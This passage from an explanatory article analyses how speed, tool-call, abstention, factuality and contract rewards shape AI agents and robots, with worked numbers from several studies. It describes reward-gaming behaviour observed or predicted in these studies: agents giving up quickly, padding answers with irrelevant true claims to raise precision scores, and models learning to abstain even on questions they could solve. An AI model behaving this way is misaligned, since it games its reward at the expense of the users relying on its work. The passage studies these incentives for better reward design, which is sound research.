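A second network, the value function, predicts the rest of the return from the camera images. In a successful attempt, this is minus the number of steps still to go. Comparing predictions 50 steps apart shows whether the robot is ahead of schedule. If the network predicted 1,000 more steps and, 50 steps later, predicts 930, the robot has gained 20 steps, so the advantage is +20. Training labels an action "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold and "negative" otherwise. The model learns to imitate all the recorded actions, with the label as part of its input.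 When the robot is put to work, the label is set to "positive", so it reproduces the kind of action that went better than expected.

The experiments started from a model that had already learned each task from human demonstrations. The table shows the effect of adding experience from the robots' own attempts.

| Task | Time limit | Change after training on robot experience |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 s | Throughput up 50% |
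| Fold a button-up shirt | 500 s | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 s | Throughput about doubled |

Because throughput counts only successes, it mixes speed with reliability. Suppose successful attempts take 150 seconds and failed ones end at a 200-second limit. Raising the success rate from 60% to 80% then increases throughput by 42%, from 12.7 to 18 an hour, although no successful attempt has become faster. Working faster would also raise the success rate in box assembly, where most failures occurred because the robot ran out of time.

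The T-shirts and shorts give the clearest evidence about speed because training on good demonstrations had already brought the success rate close to its maximum, though the policy was slow. Amin and colleagues then ran two rounds of practice, each with 300 attempts on four robots and no human corrections. The first round took the success rate above 90%, and the second mainly increased throughput. If the success rate had not changed, a 50% rise in throughput would mean that attempts took a third less time. If attempts had taken as long as before, an increase in the success rate from 90% to 100% would raise throughput by only 11%.

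Once nearly every attempt succeeds, returns differ almost entirely because of the number of steps, so the label mostly separates fast work from slow. Amin and colleagues strengthened this effect on the T-shirts and shorts task by raising the threshold until only about 10% of the data counted as positive, compared with about 40% on other tasks. Human corrections help a robot recover from large mistakes, but they could not have increased its speed in the same way, because they interrupt its work and became hard to give as the robot approached the speed of an expert operator.

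Robots trained on this reward became faster, but Amin and colleagues did not train a version without the penalty per step, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain would have come from a reward for success alone. The training method also affected speed. An older method that gives more weight to actions with high advantages, using the same data and advantages from the same value function, reached a reasonable success rate but produced much slower robots.

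### Quality above the threshold

Raters judged each attempt on several aspects of quality, and Amin and colleagues combined their judgements into a single label of success or failure. A neat fold and a barely acceptable one earn the same reward for success, but every second spent making the fold neater reduces the total. The policy that earns the most reward does just enough to pass, like the summary writer who spent 3.2 minutes on each article to reach the client's standard of 0.8. A decline in neatness would not show up in throughput, which is based on the same label. Amin and colleagues give no separate quality scores, so we can't tell whether the folds became less neat as the robots sped up.

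A developer can improve quality by making the standard for success stricter. In another experiment, the robot folded a single orange T-shirt, and an attempt counted as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up. The original policy often failed this test. After two rounds of 600 practice attempts each, the robot passed 97% of the time and still worked fast. Amin and colleagues present this as learning without human corrections, although their appendix lists several hundred correction episodes among the data for the task. But a stricter standard improves only what the raters check. To make the robot trade time against neatness more generally, the reward would need a component that rises with quality above the threshold.

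### Elapsed time in the MiniMax-M2 models

The Chinese company MiniMax applied a time reward to language-model agents that write code, search the web and produce office documents. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives the reward at each step as

α × process reward + β × speed reward + task performance,

where α and β are weights. The process reward penalises faults such as mixing languages or calling a tool in the wrong format, and it favours well-structured reasoning. The speed reward is

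h(completion time / reference time),

where h is a function that falls as its input grows. Completion time is measured on the clock, so an agent can increase this reward by running tools in parallel, which a token penalty would not encourage.

Dividing completion time by a reference time puts short and long jobs on the same scale. An agent that finishes a two-minute job in one minute earns the same speed reward as one that finishes a two-hour job in one hour. With a fixed penalty per second, the second agent would gain 60 times as much for the time it saved.

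The formula adds the speed reward whether or not the task succeeds, which can encourage the agent to fail quickly. Suppose h(x) = 1/(1 + x), β is 0.5, success is worth 1, and the agent receives the speed reward once per run. Giving up at once earns almost 0.5. An attempt that takes the reference time earns, on average, 0.25 plus its chance of success, so the agent does better to give up when that chance is below 25%. Giving the speed reward only for successful runs would remove this incentive, as gating does for length penalties.

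How often the agent receives the speed reward also matters. MiniMax's formula includes it in the reward for each step. If the agent actually received it at every step, it could earn more total reward by working slowly. With the same h and a reference time of ten minutes, the agent would receive 0.5 ten times in a run of ten one-minute steps, for a total of 5.0, and 0.33 twenty times in a run of twenty, for a total of 6.7. Giving the speed reward once per run avoids this problem.

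*The MiniMax-M2 Series* does not isolate the effect of the speed reward. It reports benchmark scores but no completion times, does not compare the model with one trained without the speed reward, and does not specify h or the weights. The design is evidence that a developer considered elapsed time worth rewarding, but it does not show that the reward made the agents faster.

MiniMax's engineers also found that speed can influence training without appearing in the reward. Their agents' runs last from seconds to hours. If the training system uses whichever runs finish first, early batches are mostly short, easy tasks and the hard ones arrive together later, which makes training unstable. If it waits for every run in order, one slow run holds up all the others. As a compromise, the system can take finished runs out of order, but only from a limited stretch of the queue, such as the 30% nearest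 the front.

### A price on calls that lead nowhere

The simplest way to get an agent to make fewer tool calls is to deduct a fixed amount from its reward for each one. If the deduction is 0.02, the agent should make a search that raises its chance of success from 70% to 75% but not one that raises it from 75% to 76%. But early in training, the agent may not yet know how to use what a call returns, so the deduction can lead it to stop searching, just as a penalty for each step can lead an untrained agent to quit.

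Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) penalize a much narrower kind of call in *RoboHarness-RL*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to control simulated robot arms through tools. Some tools only return information, such as an object's position, and others move the robot. The model first learned from successful runs by a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. In its most common failure afterwards, the model checked whether the task was complete, found that it was not, and then kept requesting information without moving the robot until it ran out of calls.

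The reward penalises exactly this behaviour:

reward = success − 0.5 × min(e, 160)/160.

Success is 1 or 0, and e is the number of information calls made between a failed completion check and the next robot movement, excluding the first four calls in each such stretch. The penalty never exceeds 0.5, so any success (at least 0.5) scores higher than any failure (at most 0), however much the agent stalled.

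The penalty also provides a training signal when all the attempts in a group fail. Suppose that, of eight failed attempts, four stall for 80 chargeable calls and four keep moving the robot. Their rewards are −0.25 and 0, so their advantages are −0.125 and +0.125. Training then favours continuing to act, even though no attempt succeeded. Li and colleagues do not divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, so this signal stays weaker than the ±0.5 from four successes and four failures. They also discard groups whose rewards differ by less than 0.05, so they train on a group of failures only if some attempts stall for at least 16 more chargeable calls than others.

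Although this reward ranks every success above every failure, the agent can still score better on average by giving up when success is unlikely. It has a tool for giving up, which carries no penalty. If continuing takes 40 penalized calls, the penalty is 0.125, so continuing is worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds 12.5%. The trained model does not seem to have learned to quit. On tasks in the LIBERO-Pro benchmark that it failed both before and after this training, its attempts to pick up and place objects rose from 2.4 to 3.2 per episode.

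The table compares the model before and after reinforcement learning. RoboTwin and LIBERO-Pro are sets of simulated tasks. The numbers of calls are averages over starting positions from which both versions succeeded.

| Test | Success before | Success after | Calls before | Calls after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, clean scenes | 31.2% | 44.0% | 23.3 | 15.4 |
| RoboTwin, randomised scenes | 26.4% | 38.0% | 21.0 | 13.1 |
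| LIBERO-Pro | 57.8% | 73.3% | 28.1 | 25.1 |

Restricting the comparison to tasks that both versions solve matters because failed episodes took about three to four times as long as successful ones during training. An average over all episodes would have fallen simply because more of them succeeded.

On RoboTwin, most of the saving came from fewer information calls, which is consistent with the stalling penalty. On LIBERO-Pro, however, the number of information calls barely changed, and the saving came mainly from fewer robot actions, which the reward does not penalise. The training rule could also explain the saving. It gives each episode a similar total weight, so each call in a short success receives a larger update than each call in a long one. This favours short successes even without a penalty. Li and colleagues did not test the reward without the stalling penalty, and they trained only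 one model on each benchmark.

The reward also separates calls that return an error from stalling. If the model names a tool that does not exist or writes a call that the software cannot read, training subtracts 0.05 from the advantage of that call alone, rather than from everything the model did, up to a total of 0.5 per episode.

### When the agent chooses how long to act

Most robot controllers choose a new action at fixed intervals, so the number of actions is proportional to the time taken. This no longer holds when the agent also decides how long each action lasts. Suppose a robot can reach its goal with ten actions of 0.1 seconds or three actions of 0.5 seconds. A penalty per action favours the three long actions, which take 1.5 seconds, while a penalty per second favours the ten short ones, which take 1 second. Taking fewer actions saves computation because the controller makes fewer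 decisions.

Wang and Beltrame (2024), in *MOSEAC*, combine both considerations. In each action, their agent receives

αₘ × task reward × (t_min / t) − αₑ,

where t is the duration of the action and t_min is the shortest duration allowed. The fraction reduces the task reward for long actions, and αₑ is a fixed cost per action. At the start of training, αₘ is 1 and αₑ is 0.1. Whenever the average reward shows a downward trend, the algorithm raises αₘ and lowers αₑ. An agent that is struggling therefore pays less for each action, which makes it less likely to give up on the task.

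The formula does not directly penalize total time. If the whole task reward comes with the last action, only that action's duration reduces it, so the agent can take slow actions until then without reducing its reward, as long as the last one is quick. If the task reward is negative, a longer action makes it less negative. The formula works as intended only if the agent earns positive rewards throughout the task.

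In a simulation of simple physical motion, Wang and Beltrame compared MOSEAC with SEAC, an earlier method that adds separate reward terms for the task, the number of actions and the time. Over 300 tasks, MOSEAC averaged 3.12 actions to SEAC's 3.19 and took about 3% less time, a statistically convincing difference in time (p = 0.004). The paper gives p = 0.020 for the number of actions, but its test statistic of −1.823 corresponds to about 0.034 in a one-sided test and 0.068 in a two-sided one. Because both methods reward speed, the comparison tests how to combine the rewards and does not show how much faster an agent becomes when speed is rewarded.

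## Paying for correct answers and for abstaining

The robot-control model in the previous section could give up on a task without a penalty. Developers of question-answering models sometimes go further and reward the model for replying "I don't know". Quantity is then the number of questions the model answers, and quality is the share of those answers that are correct.

### When a guess is worth making

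Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −c and abstaining earns a fixed payment a. If the agent has a probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering is p − c(1 − p). This exceeds a when

p > (a + c) / (1 + c).

The table applies this threshold to 100 questions on which the agent's chance of being right runs evenly from 0 to 1.

| Penalty c | Payment a | Threshold | Answered | Correct | Wrong |
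|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 50 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 25 | 21.9 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 5 | 4.9 | 0.1 |

The first row is ordinary right-or-wrong scoring, under which any guess is at least as good as abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence. A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning credit, while abstaining earns none. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining.

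Kalai and colleagues propose stating a threshold t in the instructions for each question and deducting t/(1 − t) for a mistake. This penalty is the formula above with a = 0, solved for c. A threshold of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.) Stating the threshold allows one model to suit both lenient and strict users. Otherwise, a model that is best for one group will answer too often or too rarely for the other.

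A payment for abstaining can replace part of the penalty. With a penalty of c = 1 and a payment of a = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75, the same as with c = 3 and a = 0. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward in the first scheme and doubling the result gives the second, so the two are equivalent under group-normalised training.

If a reaches 1, abstaining brings the same reward as an answer that is certain to be correct, so the agent has no reason to answer anything. It may stop answering at a much lower value of a. If its chance of being right never exceeds 0.6 and c = 1, a = 0.2 is enough. An agent with the same chance of being right on every question switches from answering everything to answering nothing at a single value of a. In a queue of questions, abstaining is even more attractive because it leaves more time for the next question.

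*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model abstain at any token, even before it finishes reasoning, for a fixed reward between 0 and 1. The size of the reward controls how often the model abstains.

### Training with three rewards

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They compared this with a scheme that also gave −1 for abstaining, which makes the threshold zero. The table shows results for Llama3.1-8B when given retrieved documents. The averages cover CRAG and three other question sets.

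| Training | CRAG: correct | Wrong | Abstained | Average: correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Abstaining earns −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Abstaining earns 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

On average, giving abstention a higher reward than a wrong answer reduced correct answers by 7.8 percentage points and wrong answers by 28.9 points. For Qwen2.5-7B without documents, correct answers fell by 10 points and wrong answers by 57.7 points. The model then answered fewer than a third of the questions.

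Wei and colleagues also varied the payment for abstaining, again with Llama on CRAG.

| Payment a | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the abstention reward from −0.5 to 0 made the model abstain on another 8.6% of the questions and lowered its share of correct answers by 1.1 percentage points, so it would have got about 13% of those questions right. The next increase raised abstentions by 9.7 points and lowered correct answers by 6.1 points, so the model would have got about 63% of those questions right. According to the formula, the first figure should be between 25% and 50% and the second between 50% and 75%. The match is rough because these are differences between separate training runs, but the model first gave up the answers that were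 least likely to be correct.

Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of 0 for abstaining (a = 0) because it gives the largest difference between the shares of correct and wrong answers. That measure is identical to the training reward with a = 0, so it favours the model trained on that reward. If each abstention counted for half a point, the model trained with a = 0.5 would lead by 51.6 to 49.2.

A smaller model came close to the all-or-nothing switch. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers. Before this training, and without the option to abstain, Granite (2 billion parameters) got 46.8% right and Qwen (4 billion) got 67.5%.

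| Payment a | Threshold | Granite: correct | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen: correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

An agent with a 46.8% chance of answering each question correctly would answer them all in the first two rows and none in the last two, and Granite nearly did so. Qwen was more selective. If it had abstained at random on 41% of the questions, it would have gotten about 40% right and 19% wrong, instead of 48.0% and 10.3%. The test had only around 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

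Training can only reinforce replies that the model already produces, so Granite's starting behaviour affected its results here more than the threshold did. On open-ended mathematics problems, it abstained 0.03% of the time before training. After training with a = −0.25, it never abstained and solved 66% of the problems. When Jha and colleagues first taught it to abstain, by supervised training on examples, training with the same reward left it abstaining on 81.2% and solving 8.6%. Its average reward was then about −0.22, compared with 0.32 without the supervised training.

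### Models that stop answering

The formula sets a threshold for each question, but a trained model may respond to its average chance of success instead. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, with no reward for abstaining. The model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered. If it had the same chance on every problem, the expected reward for answering would fall to zero at a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or 2.34.

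| Penalty c | Threshold | Abstained after 100 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.37 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 0.65 | 3% |
| 2.9 | 0.75 | 6% |
| 9.4 | 0.90 | 99% or more (two runs) |

At the highest penalty, the model abstained on every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Eight successes do not prove that its chance of solving a problem was above the 90% threshold, but for some of those problems it must have been. At the two lowest penalties, the model still answered most of the problems on which its success rate had been below the threshold.

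At a penalty of 2.9, answering every problem would have lost reward at first. But within 40 steps the model's accuracy on the training problems rose above 75%, so answering became worthwhile before the model had learned to abstain. A threshold calculated before training can therefore be out of date soon after training starts.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this effect on logic puzzles, where one verdict earned a guaranteed reward and the other earned a reward only with a valid justification. In a control condition, a lottery replaced the check and rewarded the second verdict with a probability equal to the untrained model's success rate, so that verdict had the same expected reward in both conditions at the start. In nine pairs of runs where the guaranteed reward was initially worth more, the model kept giving the second verdict in five of the runs with real checks, and two more were undecided.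 It abandoned that verdict in all nine lottery runs. Better justifications increased the reward only when they were checked. The researchers therefore suggest rewarding verified answers generously at first and reducing the reward once the success rate has risen. They did not test the lottery or this schedule with abstention.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a model can learn to abstain on every question. If answering every question loses reward on average, training lowers the tendency to answer. When questions share the parameters that control this tendency, the losses on hard questions also make the model abstain on easy ones. This collapse does not occur in a policy with a separate parameter for each question.

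The usual penalty for drifting from a reference model does not prevent the collapse. As the probability of answering approaches zero, the pull back towards the reference model fades along with the reward signal. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, so a developer watching only the reward would see an improvement. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the proof covers simplified policies and not ordinary language models. In their experiments, though, within ten training steps a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions it could still solve.

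Dividing by the standard deviation adds another distortion. Suppose seven of eight attempts abstain for a reward of 0 and one answers. The answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 4.5. When answers are this rare, training therefore encourages them whenever the chance of success exceeds 0.5, although a penalty of 4.5 should set the threshold at 0.82.

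When every attempt in a group abstains, all the rewards are equal and learning stops. *KARL* (2026) reports this collapse with rewards of +1, 0 and −1, and finds that groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions dominate what the model learns about abstaining. UCPO, the method in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), gives a group zero advantage unless it contains both a correct and a wrong answer. This removes the pressure to abstain that *KARL* identifies, but also the direct incentive to abstain on questions the model never gets right.

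### Claims in a long answer

A biography or an explanation contains many claims, and an agent can abstain on any of them by leaving it out. Suppose an agent could make 40 claims, ten each with a 95%, 70%, 40% and 10% chance of being true. If the reward is the share of claims that are correct, the agent does best by making only claims from the first ten, for an average precision of 95%. If the reward is the number of correct claims, it does best by making all 40, of which 21.5 are correct on average, a precision of 54%. If each correct claim earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1, the threshold for making a claim is a 50% chance of being true, so the agent makes 20 claims, of which 16.5 are correct on average.

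Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, combine precision with detail and relevance. If a response makes T claims and an automatic checker finds support for F of them, the reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·(1 if a judge prefers the response to the untrained model's, otherwise 0).

A response in the wrong format gets −1. Adding 1 to T prevents division by zero, but it also rewards detail, because a single correct claim earns 0.5 and fifty correct claims earn 0.98. Another claim raises the first term on average if its chance of being correct is above F/(T + 1).

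The table gives averages over six benchmarks for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's response to the original model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
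| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone increased the number of supported claims, which the formula may explain. At the untrained model's averages, F/(T + 1) is about 0.5, so adding any claim that was more likely than not to be correct tended to raise the reward. Answers did get shorter in an earlier stage, when Chen and colleagues trained the model to imitate the most precise of ten responses to each prompt. Supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5, though the examples also taught the model to reason before answering, which may have contributed to the drop.

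The fall in the win rate shows that a model can also raise its reward by filling answers with true statements of little relevance. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one early model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. Adding the detail reward improved both precision and the number of supported claims, but it did so through this kind of padding. The relevance reward reversed this, and Chen and colleagues chose the version with rewards for precision and relevance, but no explicit reward for detail, as their main model.

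The larger detail weight increased supported claims from 29.0 to 44.2 at almost the same precision, but GPT-4o preferred the original model's responses more than half the time. No person checked the claims or the preferences. Training and evaluation used versions of the same fact checker, so some of the gain in precision may reflect that checker's biases.

### Whether confidence tracks accuracy

All these thresholds assume that the agent's confidence matches its chance of being right. If an agent is 80% confident but right only 60% of the time, it will answer when c = 3 because it expects to earn 0.2 on average, but it will actually lose 0.6. Training can correct this overconfidence because the rewards depend on actual results. But it can teach the agent to abstain selectively only if the agent's internal state distinguishes the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong. The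 correction may also fail on kinds of questions that training didn't cover.

Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. Wei and colleagues found that the untrained Llama was highly confident in most of its answers but often wrong at every level of confidence. Training with their three-valued reward made confident errors much rarer. On CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the trained model abstained 84.5% of the time.

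This ability transferred only partly to mathematics. On GSM8K, which was not in its training data, the same model answered 84.6% of problems correctly and 12.7% incorrectly, and abstained on 2.7%. That is about a sixth of the problems it did not solve, compared with more than half on CRAG.

Che and colleagues propose rewarding accurate confidence directly. The model answers every question and reports a probability x of being right. It earns 1 − (1 − x)² if the answer is right and 1 − x² if it is wrong. If the true probability is p, the expected reward changes with x at the rate 2(p − x), so it is highest when x = p. With a 70% chance of being right, the model earns 0.79 on average by reporting 0.7 and 0.70 by reporting 1.

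The model also needs a reward for correctness, because a deliberately wrong answer with a reported confidence of zero would otherwise earn the maximum reward. After training, the provider withholds answers whose reported confidence is below a threshold, which it can change without retraining the model. In Che and colleagues' language-model experiments, this method increased accuracy, calibration and the share of questions answered at the same time.

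## Contracts and promised pay for AI agents

A developer who trains an agent can write any reward function, but a client who hires another company's agent can only offer money to that company, the operator. The operator chooses which language model does the work and how many tokens it may use, and the client usually sees only the result. Economists call the client the principal and the problem of hidden choices moral hazard.

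Many operators charge per token. Suppose a perfect answer to a task is worth 1 to the client, and quality after x thousand tokens is 1 − exp(−x). A thousand tokens cost the operator 0.04 and the client 0.06. A client who could set the length would stop at about 2,800 tokens, where quality is 0.94 and its net gain is 0.77. But the operator earns 0.02 on every thousand tokens, whether or not they improve the answer. At 10,000 tokens, the operator earns 0.20 instead of 0.06, and the client's net gain falls to 0.40. The operator can also save money by running a cheaper model than the one it charges for.

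Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, base this argument against payment per token on earlier work and do not test whether operators behave this way. The incentive is also the operator's, so the model writes more only if the operator trains it or sets it up to do so, as the first section explained.

*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which one language model played an employee supervising another model's work. The employee was told either to keep asking for more or to get a correct result cheaply. On a set of software repairs, employees told to work cheaply used 9,400 tokens per task instead of 21,100 and solved 48.2% of tasks instead of 48.8%. On the hardest repairs, however, success fell from 39.8% to 25.0%. Because the instructions prescribed both behaviours, the experiment does not show that payment per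 token leads employees to keep asking for more.

Xu and colleagues propose rewarding verified results per unit of cost. Extra work raises this ratio only if it solves more tasks per dollar than the average so far, which is the marginal value theorem again. But the ratio ignores how much a result is worth. Suppose an agent has solved 50 tasks for $50 and could solve 10 more for $20. Continuing would lower the ratio from 1 to 0.86 tasks per dollar, so the agent does better under this reward to stop, even if each solved task is worth $100 to the client.

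### A share of the result

Sreenivas and Larson's contract gives the operator a share r of the result's value. The operator chooses the number of tokens x to maximise

rM(1 − exp(−kx)) − cx,

where M is the quality the model would reach with unlimited tokens, k is the speed at which quality builds up and c is the cost per token. As in the earlier case of a single output with a time cost, the operator stops when the next token would cost as much as it earns, so rMk·exp(−kx) = c and

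x = (1/k)·ln(rMk/c).

Let τ stand for c/(Mk). If the share is below τ, even the first token loses money and the operator writes nothing. Above τ, quality is M(1 − τ/r), and the client keeps

(1 − r)·M·(1 − τ/r).

A larger share r raises quality but leaves the client with a smaller fraction of its value. The derivative of the client's payoff with respect to r is M(τ/r² − 1), which is zero at r = √τ, so the client's best share is √(c/(Mk)). The table uses the same task as before, with M = k = 1 and c = 0.04.

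| Operator's share | Tokens (thousands) | Quality | Client keeps | Operator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 2.53 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 3.22 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.83 |

The client does best by giving the operator a 0.2 share of the answer's value, which yields a quality of 0.80. Raising quality to 0.96 would cost 0.06 in extra tokens, but the client would have to give the operator the answer's whole value to get it. Together, the client and operator gain 0.74 at a share of 0.2, compared with 0.83 at a share of 1, a loss that arises because the client can't see the tokens. If measuring quality costs the client a fixed amount, the best share stays the same, but the contract is worth offering only if the check costs less than 0.64.

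In an appendix, Sreenivas and Larson add a fixed payment that does not depend on the result. Like the constants discussed earlier, it leaves the operator's choices unchanged, but it can change how the gains are divided. The client could charge the operator 0.83 in advance and let it keep the whole value of the answer. The operator would then use the efficient 3,220 tokens, and the client would get 0.83 instead of 0.64. Economists call this selling the firm, and Sreenivas and Larson concede that it is not always realistic. If the fixed payment cannot be negative, the client does best to set it to zero.

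### The jump between models

When the operator can choose among models, a small change in the share can cause a large change in quality. Sreenivas and Larson measured the quality curves of six small open models on competition mathematics and on multiple-choice questions from many fields. They cut off each answer at various lengths and counted how many correct answers the model had already finished. Accuracy stayed at zero for a start-up period and then followed the usual curve.

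On mathematics, the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 levels off at 50% after a start-up of 134 tokens, and that of the 3-billion-parameter version levels off at 82% after 177. The researchers set the cost per token at 0.005 for the smaller model and 0.02 for the larger, in units where one percentage point of accuracy is worth 1. At a low share, the operator profits more from the smaller model. As the share rises, the larger model's extra accuracy earns more, and the operator switches to it at a share of 0.367.

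At that point, the fitted curves imply that accuracy rises from about 47% to 70% while tokens per question fall from about 700 to 590. Higher pay gets the client a better model and shorter answers, so a client who judged effort by token counts would wrongly conclude that the operator was putting in less effort.

The cheaper, smaller model also makes the larger one more expensive for the client. If only the larger model existed, the client would do best to offer a share of 0.23 and would keep 49 points. But the operator prefers the smaller model at that share, so the client has to offer the switching share of 0.367 to get the larger one, and keeps about 45 points. This is still better for the client than accepting the smaller model, which would leave it 37 points at its best share of 0.14.

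Some pairs of models have no switching point. A distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters levels off at 75% on mathematics but needs 982 tokens before it gets anything right. At the cost the researchers chose, the operator would have to receive more than the full value of the answer to prefer the DeepSeek model to the small Llama model. In another pair, the more capable model is more profitable at every share that covers its costs.

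A long start-up also raises the lowest share at which the operator will work. In the earlier table, a start-up of 3,000 tokens would raise that minimum from 0.04 to 0.23, above the otherwise best share of 0.2. A fixed payment could not make up the difference, because the operator could keep it and write nothing.

Sreenivas and Larson then checked whether simple learning programs would find these solutions by trial and error. They used bandit algorithms, which estimate the reward from each option and try the uncertain ones more often. In each of 2,000 rounds, the operator's program received a random share, picked one of two models and one of 21 token limits, and earned its share of the accuracy on 16 questions minus the cost. A second program, playing the client, then tried 21 possible shares over 3,000 rounds against the trained operator.

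| Pair of models, mathematics | Predicted switching share | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B and 3B | 0.367 | 0.409 |
| DeepSeek, 1.5B and 7B | 0.731 | 0.817 |
| Gemma, smaller and larger | 0.255 | 0.286 |

The client's program settled close to the share that the theory recommends. This result is a consistency check, because the operator's program used the same function of the share as the theory, and the researchers chose most of the costs so that a switching point would exist. They ran each test with one random seed. The language models did not learn, because the bandit algorithm only chose between them and set their limits.

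### Learning what to pay at each step

In a longer job, the principal can offer a new payment at every step. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) trained both the principal and the agent in this setting. At each step, the principal sees the state of the task and announces a non-negative payment for each possible outcome. The agent then acts, and the principal sees the outcome but not the action.

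In one of their examples, the agent chooses between a costly action and a free one. The costly action takes 0.8 of effort and brings the outcome the principal wants 90% of the time. The free one brings it 10% of the time. The outcome is worth 14/9 to the principal, or about 1.56. Taken as a single step, a payment of b for the good outcome makes the costly action worthwhile if

0.9b − 0.8 ≥ 0.1b,

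so b has to be at least 1. At exactly 1, the principal keeps 0.50 on average, compared with 0.16 if it pays nothing. At 0.99, the agent takes the free action and the principal keeps only 0.06. A principal that learns the right payment with a slight error can therefore lose nearly everything. The remedy that Ivanov and colleagues suggest is to pay a little extra, which they call nudging. A payment of 1.05 would cost the principal 0.045 on average and leave a margin for error.

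When a job has several steps, the agent also takes later payments into account. In training, the agent learns its best response to the current payments, then the principal learns the best payments given that response, and the cycle repeats. For each state, the principal chooses the action it wants and calculates the smallest payments that make the agent prefer it. Ivanov and colleagues prove that for a job of T steps, if each round is solved exactly, at most T + 1 rounds lead to a solution in which neither side could do better from any point onwards.

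With neural networks, the rounds are only approximate. On randomly generated decision trees, the learned payments still brought the principal within 1% to 2% of the best possible result against an agent that responded perfectly, even without nudging.

A harder test used the Coin Game, in which two agents collect red and blue coins on a 7-by-7 grid. An agent earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for a coin of the other's, so the pair earns most when each collects only its own colour. Agents trained selfishly collect both. The principal was meant to get the highest total reward while paying the agents as little as possible. It learned payments that raised the total to that of fully cooperative agents, and these payments came to just over 30% of the total.

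The researchers then trained new agents from scratch with the same payments. These agents followed the principal's recommendations in about 80% to 90% of states, and the total stayed close to its level in training. When the researchers spent the same budget by adding a constant percentage to the agents' rewards, the total was much lower. That scheme overpaid in some states and underpaid in others, where the agents went back to taking each other's coins.

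These payments were part of the reward in training, so the agents could learn from them. Unlike a client, the principal could use the agents' own value estimates during training, and in the Coin Game it could see their actions.

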